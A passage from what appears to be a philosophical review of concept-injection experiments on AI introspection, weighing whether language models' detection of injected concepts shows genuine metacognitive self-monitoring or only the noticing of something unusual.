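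Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a different objection in *Dissociating direct access from inference in AI introspection* (2026). According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect something unusual but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common one. This is evidence against the model reading the concept directly, but it doesn't rule out a judgment about the model's own state. Hampton's memory flag would be just as uninformative about content, and so is the feeling of knowing a name one can't produce.

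Singh and colleagues similarly concede that a model in their experiment could monitor its states without being able to distinguish an unusual state caused by the prompt from one caused by an injection. If its report means "my state is unusual", it is about the model even though it is wrong about the cause. If it means only "something here is odd", it may be no more about the model than a reader's surprise at a strange sentence is about the reader. We can't determine from the three conditions which it means.

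More accurate detection wouldn't settle the question either. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but a simple detector of unusually strong activity might do the same. We need to know what the signal does inside the model. Singh and colleagues think *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others, takes first steps toward finding out, but they conclude that there still isn't enough evidence of metacognitive monitoring.
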